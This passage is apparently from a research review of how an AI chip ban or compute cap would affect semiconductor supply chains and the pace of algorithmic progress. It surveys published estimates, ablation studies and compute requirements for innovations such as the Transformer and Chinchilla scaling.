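| Nvidia's chip designs | 93% of revenue from data centres | Games, PCs, cars and others | Research shrinks unless profits from earlier years support it |

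#### Manufacturing processes

Logic chips fit the first view best. Kundojjala and colleagues find that Apple has taken more than half the output of each new TSMC process at its launch since 2014, and sometimes nearly all of it. Apple's purchases paid for the expensive early period when many chips are faulty, while AI chip designers mostly used processes one or two generations older. TSMC invested $98 billion from 2019 to 2022, before AI demand took off.

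That pattern is now changing. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to take only 48 percent of TSMC's 2 nm output. They describe the next process, A16, as built for high-performance computing, and phone makers will skip it. They expect Apple to return for A14, which TSMC is designing for both phones and large processors, and to take 67 percent of that output. Without AI buyers, A16 would therefore have few customers, but A14 would still have Apple, its largest.

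TSMC's A14 process is also well advanced. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the company's October earnings call, reports that TSMC plans volume production for 2028 and that more customers are helping to develop A14 than were helping with 2 nm at the same stage. TSMC would have little reason to abandon a nearly finished process that Apple wants.

The processes after A14 are less certain because each takes more research than the last and the phone market has almost stopped growing. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone sales would fall by more than 10 percent during the year because AI demand had pushed up the price of memory. A ban would partly reverse that price increase, which would help phone sales just as TSMC needed them more, though probably not enough to replace AI demand.

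#### Memory

Manufacturers build HBM from the same kind of memory that PCs and phones use. If demand from AI servers disappeared, research into smaller memory cells would still have customers, but research into taller stacks and faster connections would have few. Manufacturers would probably switch their HBM lines to ordinary memory, which would increase its supply by nearly 30 percent, based on the wafer figures above. With more supply and no demand from AI servers, prices and profits would fall, leaving less money for all memory research, including research that benefits phones.

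The HBM market has already lost one large group of buyers. In late 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before new US export controls took effect, and buyers other than the four big designers took up to 38 percent of supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world market then shrank from $7.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, before recovering to $7.9 billion in the second, though quarterly figures like these are uncertain. Memory makers recovered quickly because American AI companies were buying more, but a worldwide ban would remove those buyers too.

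A halt in HBM development would matter a great deal to AI. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 memory made up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, compared with 13 percent for logic and 15 percent for packaging. Phone makers might finance a denser processor, but much of its extra speed would go unused in an AI chip without better memory.

#### Packaging and chip design

Phone makers have supported packaging research before. In 2016, Apple paid for the development of InFO, a TSMC method that makes phones thinner, and Kundojjala and colleagues credit it as the basis for AI packaging. They also expect Apple's most powerful Mac processors to use some newer chip-stacking methods. So even without AI buyers, packaging would not return to its state of ten years ago.

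Phone makers would have no reason to replace the part of TSMC's capital spending that pays for very large AI packages. TSMC already makes packages five times the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print at once, and it is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area. The largest would cover about 120 square centimetres, roughly the size of a phone. According to VectorShift's summary of TSMC's earnings call for the end of 2025, packaging, mask-making and other items would take 10 to 20 percent of the company's capital spending in 2026. At the current budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, that is $6 billion to $13 billion, part of which pays for AI packages.

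AI chip design would also lose most of its funding. Games still need graphics processors, and scientists still need fast arithmetic, but Nvidia has let its chips get slower at the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientists want, which suggests that scientists are too small a market to shape its designs. For a time, buyers might not notice a slowdown in design because prices would fall. With a gross margin of 75 percent, Nvidia could halve its prices and still charge twice what its products cost to make. That would be a one-time doubling of the computing that a dollar buys.

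#### Chipmaking equipment

If AI orders disappeared, equipment makers could lose a larger share of their sales than chipmakers, since chipmakers buy most of their machines when they expand or adopt a new process. According to TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand*, TSMC plans to convert existing 5 nm lines to 3 nm, which would let it reuse the building and much of the machinery. It could convert lines left idle by the loss of AI orders to its next process in the same way and buy fewer new machines.

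TSMC's heavy investment from 2019 to 2022 shows that phones and PCs can support large equipment orders. The next generation of machines is more exposed to a loss of AI buyers. High-NA EUV, ASML's latest lithography technology, can print finer features than earlier machines, but TSMC plans to adopt it only in 2030, when it expects the cost to have fallen. If a ban left TSMC with spare capacity, it might wait longer, and ASML would have to finance further improvements with fewer sales.

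### How long the effects would take

Chip suppliers would still receive some money after AI companies stopped placing new orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity by October 2026, including $203 billion in the financial year that ends in January 2028. Multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase in these commitments. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), SK hynix describes its memory as "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes deals still under negotiation. Signed long-term contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. A government that banned AI chips might also release buyers from their contracts.

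Installed chips would keep working if all chip production stopped. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues found that rental prices were still rising for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old, so age alone does not make a chip worthless within a few years. If every chip lasted five years, about 85 percent of today's capacity would remain three years after production stopped and 60 percent after four, because so many chips are new. The rest would disappear during the fifth year. A shortage of new chips would also give owners a reason to repair old ones and keep them longer.

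Construction adds further delays. Epoch AI estimates the time from planning to use at different scales of investment:

- about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips
- one to two years to build a data centre, and up to three for a very large one
- about two years to upgrade a chip factory, including 12 to 18 months' wait for ASML's machines
- four to five years to build a new leading-edge factory, including permits

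Determined companies can beat some of these typical times. Elon Musk's company xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Chip factories are harder to speed up. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, but the latest 3 nm factory it is adding in Taiwan will not start volume production until the first half of 2028, even though customers want more chips now.

The world's capacity to make and house chips could keep growing for two or three years after a ban if companies finished the projects they had already begun. If they cancelled those projects, the lost capacity would outlast the ban, because replacing a cancelled factory would take another four to five years. Idle production lines could restart fairly soon.

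A cut in research would take longest to affect the chips on sale. TSMC could reduce its research tomorrow and still deliver A14 in 2028, and chip designers would spend several more years releasing products that use it. Price-performance data from the first two or three years of a ban could therefore make chip progress look independent of AI buyers, because any research cuts would not yet have affected those products.

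## What past models and papers show about algorithmic progress

If a restriction kept developers from using more compute, further progress would have to come from better algorithms and data. Estimates of how fast these have improved range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers have measured different things. With training compute frozen, a 15-fold gain in effective compute would take a year and a half if algorithms improved sixfold a year, but nearly six years if they improved 1.6-fold a year.

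### The threefold estimate

The most widely cited estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Algorithmic progress in language models* from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through a problem.

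A model's error in predicting text depends mainly on its number of parameters N (the values that training adjusts) and the amount of training text D. Ho and colleagues took a known formula for this relationship and added time:

error = (A / N^α) × e^(−a × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b × t)

Here t is the publication date in years, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the data. The constants a and b show how fast the error shrank for models of the same size with the same amount of text. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the compute needed for a given error halves in

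halving time = ln 2 / (a/α + b/β)

The estimated doubling time for algorithmic efficiency was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

Ho and colleagues warn that developers adopted new methods and larger budgets at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Their estimated rate of algorithmic progress, applied to 2014 through 2023, implies that better algorithms were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, but no comparison within their data shows a gain that large. They also estimate that compute produced 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance and algorithms produced 5 to 40 percent.

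The formula treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this could bias the estimate. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the formula counts some of the gains from algorithms as gains from compute, and the estimate is too low. If they use less compute, the estimate is too high. Whitfill compared the fitted constants with results from experiments that kept the algorithms fixed, and made a first-pass estimate that the rate is about nine times too high. Dividing the original rate by nine on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.12-fold a year. The evidence for that correction is weak, but the assumption of equal skill is clearly wrong. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the compute needed for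 the same capability differs between developers by up to 61-fold.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that innovations whose advantage grows with scale inflate the estimate of algorithmic progress. If the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, had ten times the advantage at 2025 scale that it had at 2018 scale, developers who only built larger Transformers in between would appear to have made a tenfold algorithmic gain. Byrnes draws on experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer. He guesses that other changes to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 1.3-fold a year, though he says he is not an expert.

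### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Predicting text is only a rough guide to what recent models can do, and the best models soon get nearly full marks on most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then related capability to compute:

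capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, while b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used the same methods throughout. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

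The uncertainty range is 1-fold to 50-fold, largely because the data include only four models from each of the three Llama generations, and the estimates differ between generations. The first two generations imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The central estimate is that algorithmic progress alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 units for the best models when compute also grows. If these estimates are right, freezing training compute would remove a little under half of the growth in capability. But the calculation assumes that new methods help small and large models equally, and that researchers would have found them without more compute.

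Catch-up progress has been much faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours restrictions on AI, measured it for 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, MIRI found the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median rate was 16-fold a year. An average weighted towards the scores with better data was 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60. Its overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

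Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate the trend. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. That corresponds to a roughly 40-fold reduction in training compute per year.

The rates for individual scores vary widely, though, from twofold to 30,000-fold a year in the full post. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, objected that some of the lines start from models such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers may have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average falls to 44-fold, while the median stays at 16-fold. Shah accepted that these models were not the main cause of the high rates, but he still considers the rates too high. Newer developers may have tuned their models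 to the benchmarks, and newer models often use more compute when they answer, which training compute does not include. Even so, he agrees that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. For the year to September 2026, he forecast about a 13-fold fall in the compute needed for one particular score, and MIRI forecast 20-fold.

Followers have an advantage over leaders because they know that the capability is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on a stronger model's answers. None of this helps a developer trying to build the best model in the world. A rate of 16-fold or 60-fold therefore shows how quickly an existing capability might spread under a cap, but not how quickly the frontier would advance.

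At the frontier, compute seems to matter more than better methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* finds that frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it studied, while methods shared by all developers improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, shared methods supplied about a fifth of the combined growth in compute and efficiency. Developers' private methods improved efficiency further, but the paper still predicts that frontier progress will slow if it has to rely more on better methods.

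### Better data and stronger teachers

Epoch AI suggests that better data may explain most of the measured progress, drawing on arguments by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 uses almost the same design and training method as Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger data set that better matches the tasks people care about, including those in benchmarks. AI companies also spend heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply examples and answers written by human experts, each had revenue of about $1 billion. Millidge admits he has no detailed evidence. He suggests testing his explanation by training old and new designs on both old and new data, using the same compute each time.

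The NanoGPT speedrun, a programming contest that began in 2024, comes close to removing the effect of data from measurements of algorithmic progress. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. They all use the same data, and the model's size stays nearly constant. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the contest records to estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-2 fell 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or about 30-fold in total. Some of the improvements work only for very small models, so the rate may not apply to larger ones.

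Gundlach estimates that changes in data added roughly another tenfold gain, which raises the rate to 2.2-fold a year. But he doubts that most of this gain came from better text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times over, so it could have saved compute by collecting more text of the same quality. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the amount held constant, cut the compute needed only two- to fourfold. He finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

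Byrnes makes a similar calculation for nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2. He suggests that this reduction might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient software and 8 from better data. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they show how a large fall in cost can include only a modest gain from algorithms in the narrow sense.

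In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's BERT with 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute Google had already used to train BERT. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their 2025 estimate for this reason. MIRI included them, reasoning that existing models will in practice help train later ones.

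A cap on training compute would affect data and distillation differently. Companies could keep paying experts to write examples. They could also distil today's best models into cheaper ones, but those gains would run out as the cheaper models approached the performance of the originals, unless developers found another way to build stronger models to distil.

| Estimate | What it measures | Improvement per year |
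|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2018–2026 | Changes to the learning algorithm other than the Transformer | About 1.3x at most |
| Gundlach, 2019–2026 | Operations to train a small model on the same data | 1.6x; 2.2x with changes in data |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a given accuracy in predicting text | 2.7x (1.8–6.3x) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training compute for a given capability, without known distilled models | 6x (1–50x) |
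| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Least training compute of any model with a given score | 16x median, 57x weighted average |

Policy papers quote different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives 3- to 60-fold a year. These figures imply very different estimates of how long a compute threshold would stay effective.

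In a review, Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 50-fold, once post-training is included. Hardly anyone has measured post-training, because developers publish little about the compute it takes. Epoch AI also notes that at this rate DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, although the two designs are not very different. It is not sure that better data and scale-dependent innovations fully explain such a gap.

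### The compute behind 36 innovations

All of these rates come from a period when developers had more compute every year, so they do not show how much of that compute the discoveries needed. Barnett (2025) studied this question in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, using the papers that introduced the new methods.

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both were leading open models, which anyone could download, and their developers had described the training in detail. The innovations include model designs, ways of preparing text, faster number formats and methods for spreading a training run across many chips. Barnett chose them for their use in a leading model rather than for how often other researchers cited them.

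For each innovation, Barnett estimated the operations needed to train every model in the original paper, including those used only for comparison, and added them up. Some authors supplied figures directly. Barnett also added up the rated speeds of the researchers' chips. The team that invented the Transformer, for example, used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 at full speed could repeat all the paper's experiments in about 11 hours.

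Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check them with a few steps of training instead of a complete run. But they often needed a lot of hardware. One method for dividing a model among chips took the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s to test.

#### How many innovations a cap would have allowed

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s per developer. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. He suggests combining caps with other measures, such as laws.

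The count does not depend much on the exact level of the cap. An Epoch AI formula that Gundlach quotes gives about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2's training compute, and 21 of the 36 innovations took no more than that. If the true figure were three times higher or lower, which Gundlach considers possible, the cap would have allowed between 17 and 24. But a count by date from Barnett's catalogue shows that the cap would have affected old and new innovations very differently.

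| Year of innovation | Innovations | Within GPT-2's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The cap would have allowed nearly all of the older innovations and none of those from 2024, which took between 1.4 and 200 times as much compute as GPT-2. Barnett's figure of about half is an average over a decade. A cap at that level today would probably rule out most experiments of the kind that leading developers publish.

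Less evidence supports the result for hardware. Only 23 of the 36 entries include a figure for hardware, and the most recent of those is from November 2023. Most of the innovations that a limit of eight H100s would have excluded are methods for training on many chips at once, which a developer with eight chips would hardly need.

A hardware cap also restricts researchers less if they are willing to run the hardware for longer. Eight H100s running at 30 percent of their rated speed would need about nine days to perform as many operations as GPT-2's training required, and in a year they would perform nearly 40 times as many. Similarly, the strictness of a cap on operations depends on how often the allowance renews. Barnett gives the example of 10^21 FLOP a month.

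#### Growing requirements

Excluding the nine innovations that took negligible FLOP, Barnett finds that the operations used to develop each innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The capacity of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Price-performance improved about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the increase.

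If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Running at 30 percent of their rated speed, those chips would need 39 days to do that much computation. The work would cost about $3.2 million at the 2024 rental price Gundlach uses, $3.44 an hour per H100. A start-up might be able to afford that, but a cap of a few hundred H100s would make the work much slower. Barnett expects caps near the projected level to slow algorithmic progress. Such caps would still be only a hundredth to a tenth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

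The projection assumes that researchers use more compute because discoveries require it. Discoveries may require more because researchers have already made the easy ones, or because some methods show their value only in larger models. But researchers may also use more compute because they have it. Barnett finds that teams with more hardware performed more operations, which fits either explanation.

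### Costs that the papers leave out

A team may have tried many ideas before finding one that worked, but Barnett's figures include only the experiments in the final paper. They also leave out the earlier research behind each innovation. Researchers therefore used more compute than the figures show, perhaps much more, though nobody has measured the difference. A compute cap that allowed the published experiments might still have prevented the work that led to them.

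Testing a method in a large model can take more compute than the original research. In one example from Barnett's catalogue, OpenAI researchers used about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP to develop a way of training models to fill a gap in the middle of a text, and DeepSeek later used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a paper that confirmed its value. For most other methods, the catalogue counts only the compute used in the paper that introduced them. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says in Epoch AI's review that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives an example of the reverse, multi-query attention, which saves memory and helps little in small models but a lot in large ones. A researcher under a tight compute cap might have discarded it.

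Closed laboratories may need a different amount of compute to discover innovations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have far more compute than most of the teams in the catalogue and publish fewer of their methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* finds that a meaningful part of the gain in efficiency is proprietary, so the innovations missing from the catalogue probably matter, but it is unknown whether they took more compute to discover.

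The catalogue also leaves out post-training. Barnett notes that this stage has usually taken much less compute than pre-training, so its innovations may also take less compute to develop, but developers are now spending more on it. Some post-training methods also need a capable model to work on. Epoch AI thinks training GPT-2 to reason step by step would have been a waste of time, even if someone had thought of it. A cap that kept models at that size could have hidden the value of this method, one of the most important recent advances. Epoch AI estimates that it improved results on some benchmarks by about as much as using ten times the training compute would have.

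#### Counting innovations and weighing them

Barnett gives each innovation equal weight, although some save far more compute than others. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that switching to the Transformer improved performance as much as using about seven times more compute with earlier designs, with a range from 3 to 46. The Transformer was also among the innovations in the catalogue that took the least compute to develop, well under a cap at GPT-2's level. FlashAttention, which speeds up a central part of the Transformer by moving less data in and out of memory, could also have been developed under that cap.

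The same cap would have blocked the Chinchilla study, in which Google DeepMind worked out how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. The study used about 10^23 FLOP, over 50 times the cap. Ho and colleagues calculate that its findings cut the compute needed to train a very large model by a factor of two to four. The cap would also have blocked the papers that introduced two main features of DeepSeek-V3. The first feature divides the model into many small parts and uses only a few for each word, and the second reduces the memory needed for long texts.

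Weighting innovations by value could therefore make a cap look weaker or stronger than the simple count does. A cap imposed in 2016 would have allowed the largest gain in the catalogue. The same cap imposed in 2022 would have come too late to affect the Transformer but would have blocked several of the main improvements to it.

#### Research under a cap

Past researchers did not have to work within a compute cap. Barnett expects that under one, they would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small models. The compute they used is therefore not the minimum they needed, and the count may overstate how many innovations a cap would prevent.

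University researchers already work with less compute than large companies, and they produced seven of the 36 innovations. Six of the seven, including FlashAttention and AdamW, took less than 10^21 FLOP. Both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use AdamW, a method for adjusting a model's parameters. But companies produced the other 29 innovations, and university researchers could build on what those companies published.

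*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-lasting limit on compute might direct research towards algorithms that make better use of small training runs, which some academic work already pursues. It also finds that past progress has mostly favoured large runs, so the historical rate may be a poor guide to how fast research on small runs would advance. The NanoGPT contest offers a hint, since its entrants are still finding improvements while making their record attempts on eight H100s, the same amount of hardware as in Barnett's cap. However, they can also use ideas from companies with thousands of times as many chips.

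## Experiments on whether algorithmic gains need large-scale computing

Experiments can separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger compute budgets, which are mixed together in the historical record. Researchers train an old design and a new one with equal compute, then repeat the comparison in larger runs. If the new design saves the same share of compute at every scale, a cap on training compute would not reduce that saving. If the share grows with the size of the run, a cap would remove part of the benefit.

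### What small models gain from better algorithms

An ablation measures the value of a single innovation. Researchers replace one innovation in a modern model with the older method, retrain the model, and measure how many times more compute it needs to match the original's error in predicting text. That factor is the innovation's compute-equivalent gain.

Hans Gundlach, who also analysed the NanoGPT contest, used this method with colleagues at MIT in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first posted the paper in November 2025 and presented it at ICML, a large machine learning conference, in 2026. They wanted to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They took this estimate to cover 2012 to 2023.

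The ablations used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, far smaller than a commercial model. Most of the gains were small. Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing each word's position in the text, gave a gain of 1.44. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67. The largest gain, 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers inside the model before each processing step instead of after it. Different schedules for shrinking the parameter adjustments during training changed the result by less than 5 percent.

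When the team reversed four innovations at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying their separate gains predicts 3.55 times. The parts of a modern model suit one another, so putting one old part into it can do more harm than that part did in the old design. Studies that multiply the results of separate ablations may therefore exaggerate total progress.

The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer compares all the words in a passage directly. With every tested innovation included, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for innovations that the team could not easily test, such as better data, raises the total to about 76-fold. That still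 leaves a factor of 290 between the small-scale results and the historical estimate.

### Gains that grow with compute

To explain the difference, *On the Origin* compares Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The Transformer's 7.9-fold efficiency advantage over the LSTM applies at an error of 5.3. At a stricter target of 4.4, the same Transformer design was 29 times as efficient as the LSTM.

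A formula for how error falls with compute shows why the advantage grows:

error = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and A is a constant. E is the error that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used, because text is partly unpredictable, and the paper sets it at 1.9. The scaling exponent, α, determines how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the error.

If an innovation changes only A, it saves the same share of compute at every scale. If it changes α, the saving depends on scale. The fitted exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times more compute cuts the removable error by 19 percent in a Transformer and 14 percent in an LSTM. Halving the removable error takes about 1,700 times more compute with a Transformer and 31,000 times more with an LSTM. Each halving therefore makes the Transformer's compute advantage 18 times larger.

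Most innovations since 2017 did not change the exponent much. A version of the Transformer without four of them had an exponent of 0.089.

The paper identifies one more scale-dependent innovation, the Chinchilla study's rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Under an earlier rule from OpenAI researchers, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule, both would grow by a factor of about 3.2. Following the older rule wasted little compute at the scales where its inventors tested it, but more in larger runs. Gundlach's team calculated this from published formulas instead of training new models, and assumed that developers had switched from the older rule to the Chinchilla rule.

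The team then extended the results to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x |
| Earlier rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7x |
| All other innovations included | 2.6x |
| Total | 3,360x |

The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the historical estimate. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply.

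A cap on compute would not have removed the full 88 percent, because the Transformer also helps in small models. *On the Origin* estimates that all the innovations together would be worth about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 scale. Over 11 years, those gains average 1.3-fold and 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is a little over a third of the larger, so by this estimate nearly two-thirds of the measured progress depended on the growth of compute.

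That share depends on the level at which compute stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses higher figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper to compare growing compute with runs held at 10^18 FLOP. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and about every 13 months at the fixed level. Almost all of the gain at the fixed level came from the switch to the Transformer.

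#### Compute growth that looks like algorithmic progress

Scale-dependent innovations also make the rate of algorithmic progress hard to define. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model every year, changing only the amount of compute, which grows 4.1-fold annually. The model is a mixture of experts, a Transformer divided into many parts that uses only a few of them for each word. *On the Origin* calculates that the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63 percent a year, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would stay at twofold.

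As Byrnes argued, a study that used the LSTM as its baseline would record steady algorithmic progress even though the developer had invented nothing new. Calculations that multiply compute growth by a fixed rate of algorithmic progress would therefore overstate how much progress continues after a freeze.

### Innovations that help at any scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago asked whether language models could keep improving if a government restricted hardware. They sorted innovations into compute-independent ones, which give similar gains in small and large runs, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even make results worse in small runs but give large gains when compute increases.

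The experiments tested five innovations at two model sizes using nanoGPT, a simple program for training models like GPT-2. The table shows the compute-equivalent gain over a model with none of the five. A value below 1 means the innovation made training less compute-efficient.

| Innovation | Expected type | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (compares each word with only some earlier words) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
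| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation (rescales numbers inside the model) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The three independent innovations together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The results show that a developer with very little compute can still benefit from better algorithms. They also agree fairly well with the MIT ablations, in which rotary encoding gave a gain of 1.44. But the combined gain from the compute-independent innovations fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so these innovations may not be fully independent of compute. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The team also stopped each run after 50,000 steps, whereas full training of the standard nanoGPT model takes about 600,000, and an innovation that speeds up early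 training may matter less by the end.

The two compute-dependent innovations became less harmful in the larger model, but neither produced a gain. Sanderson and colleagues instead take their evidence for large gains from earlier papers. They estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain from the Transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain from mixture of experts. The Transformer estimate comes from comparing its translation results with those of its rivals in 2017. The 11-fold figure is weak evidence because it comes from comparing the chip time used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways.

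Some innovations also save resources that a count of training operations does not measure. FlashAttention barely changed the number of operations, but it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320. It would therefore help a developer with limited chips much more than one with limited operations. Multi-query attention saves little in training but made the text-producing part of one translation model 12 times faster, a benefit that a training compute threshold would not affect.

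### How far the small experiments can be extended

The largest weakness of the MIT study is that its experiments used far less compute than the models it is meant to explain. Epoch AI calls the study's extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude in compute "heroic". The relationship between compute and efficiency might change over that range. Epoch AI still gives the scale-dependent explanation considerable weight, partly because other researchers have also found that some designs scale better than others.

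The total gain is very sensitive to the exponents. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the 3,360-fold total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the error at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value. The published total has already fallen by about half, from 6,930-fold in the abstract of *On the Origin* on the conference website to 3,360-fold in the paper's latest version. The share from scale-dependent innovations has been more stable, at close to 90 percent in one version and 88 percent in the other, and those innovations account for most of the gain in all of the paper's sensitivity tests.

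The result also depends on the LSTM being a fair baseline. The team used a single-layer design based on a strong recipe from 2017, confirmed that a second layer made it worse, and removed dropout, which was hurting its performance. But researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between the two. According to *On the Origin*, a 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs, but studies from 2017 and 2022 found that changing a model's design hardly affects the exponent.

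Newer LSTMs perform much better than older ones. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a modern variant, the xLSTM, consistently reaches a lower error than a Transformer with the same compute. An older LSTM is still a reasonable starting point for measuring what changed after 2012. However, it doesn't show what researchers would have used if nobody had invented the Transformer, since they might have improved the LSTM instead.

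The study also assumes that mixture of experts gives a fixed twofold gain, which probably makes it understate the importance of scale. Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both papers suggest that mixture of experts is a scale-dependent innovation.

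#### Data and post-training

Both teams studied pre-training and did not vary the data in their own experiments, so they may have missed an important source of progress. Epoch AI notes that models had recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

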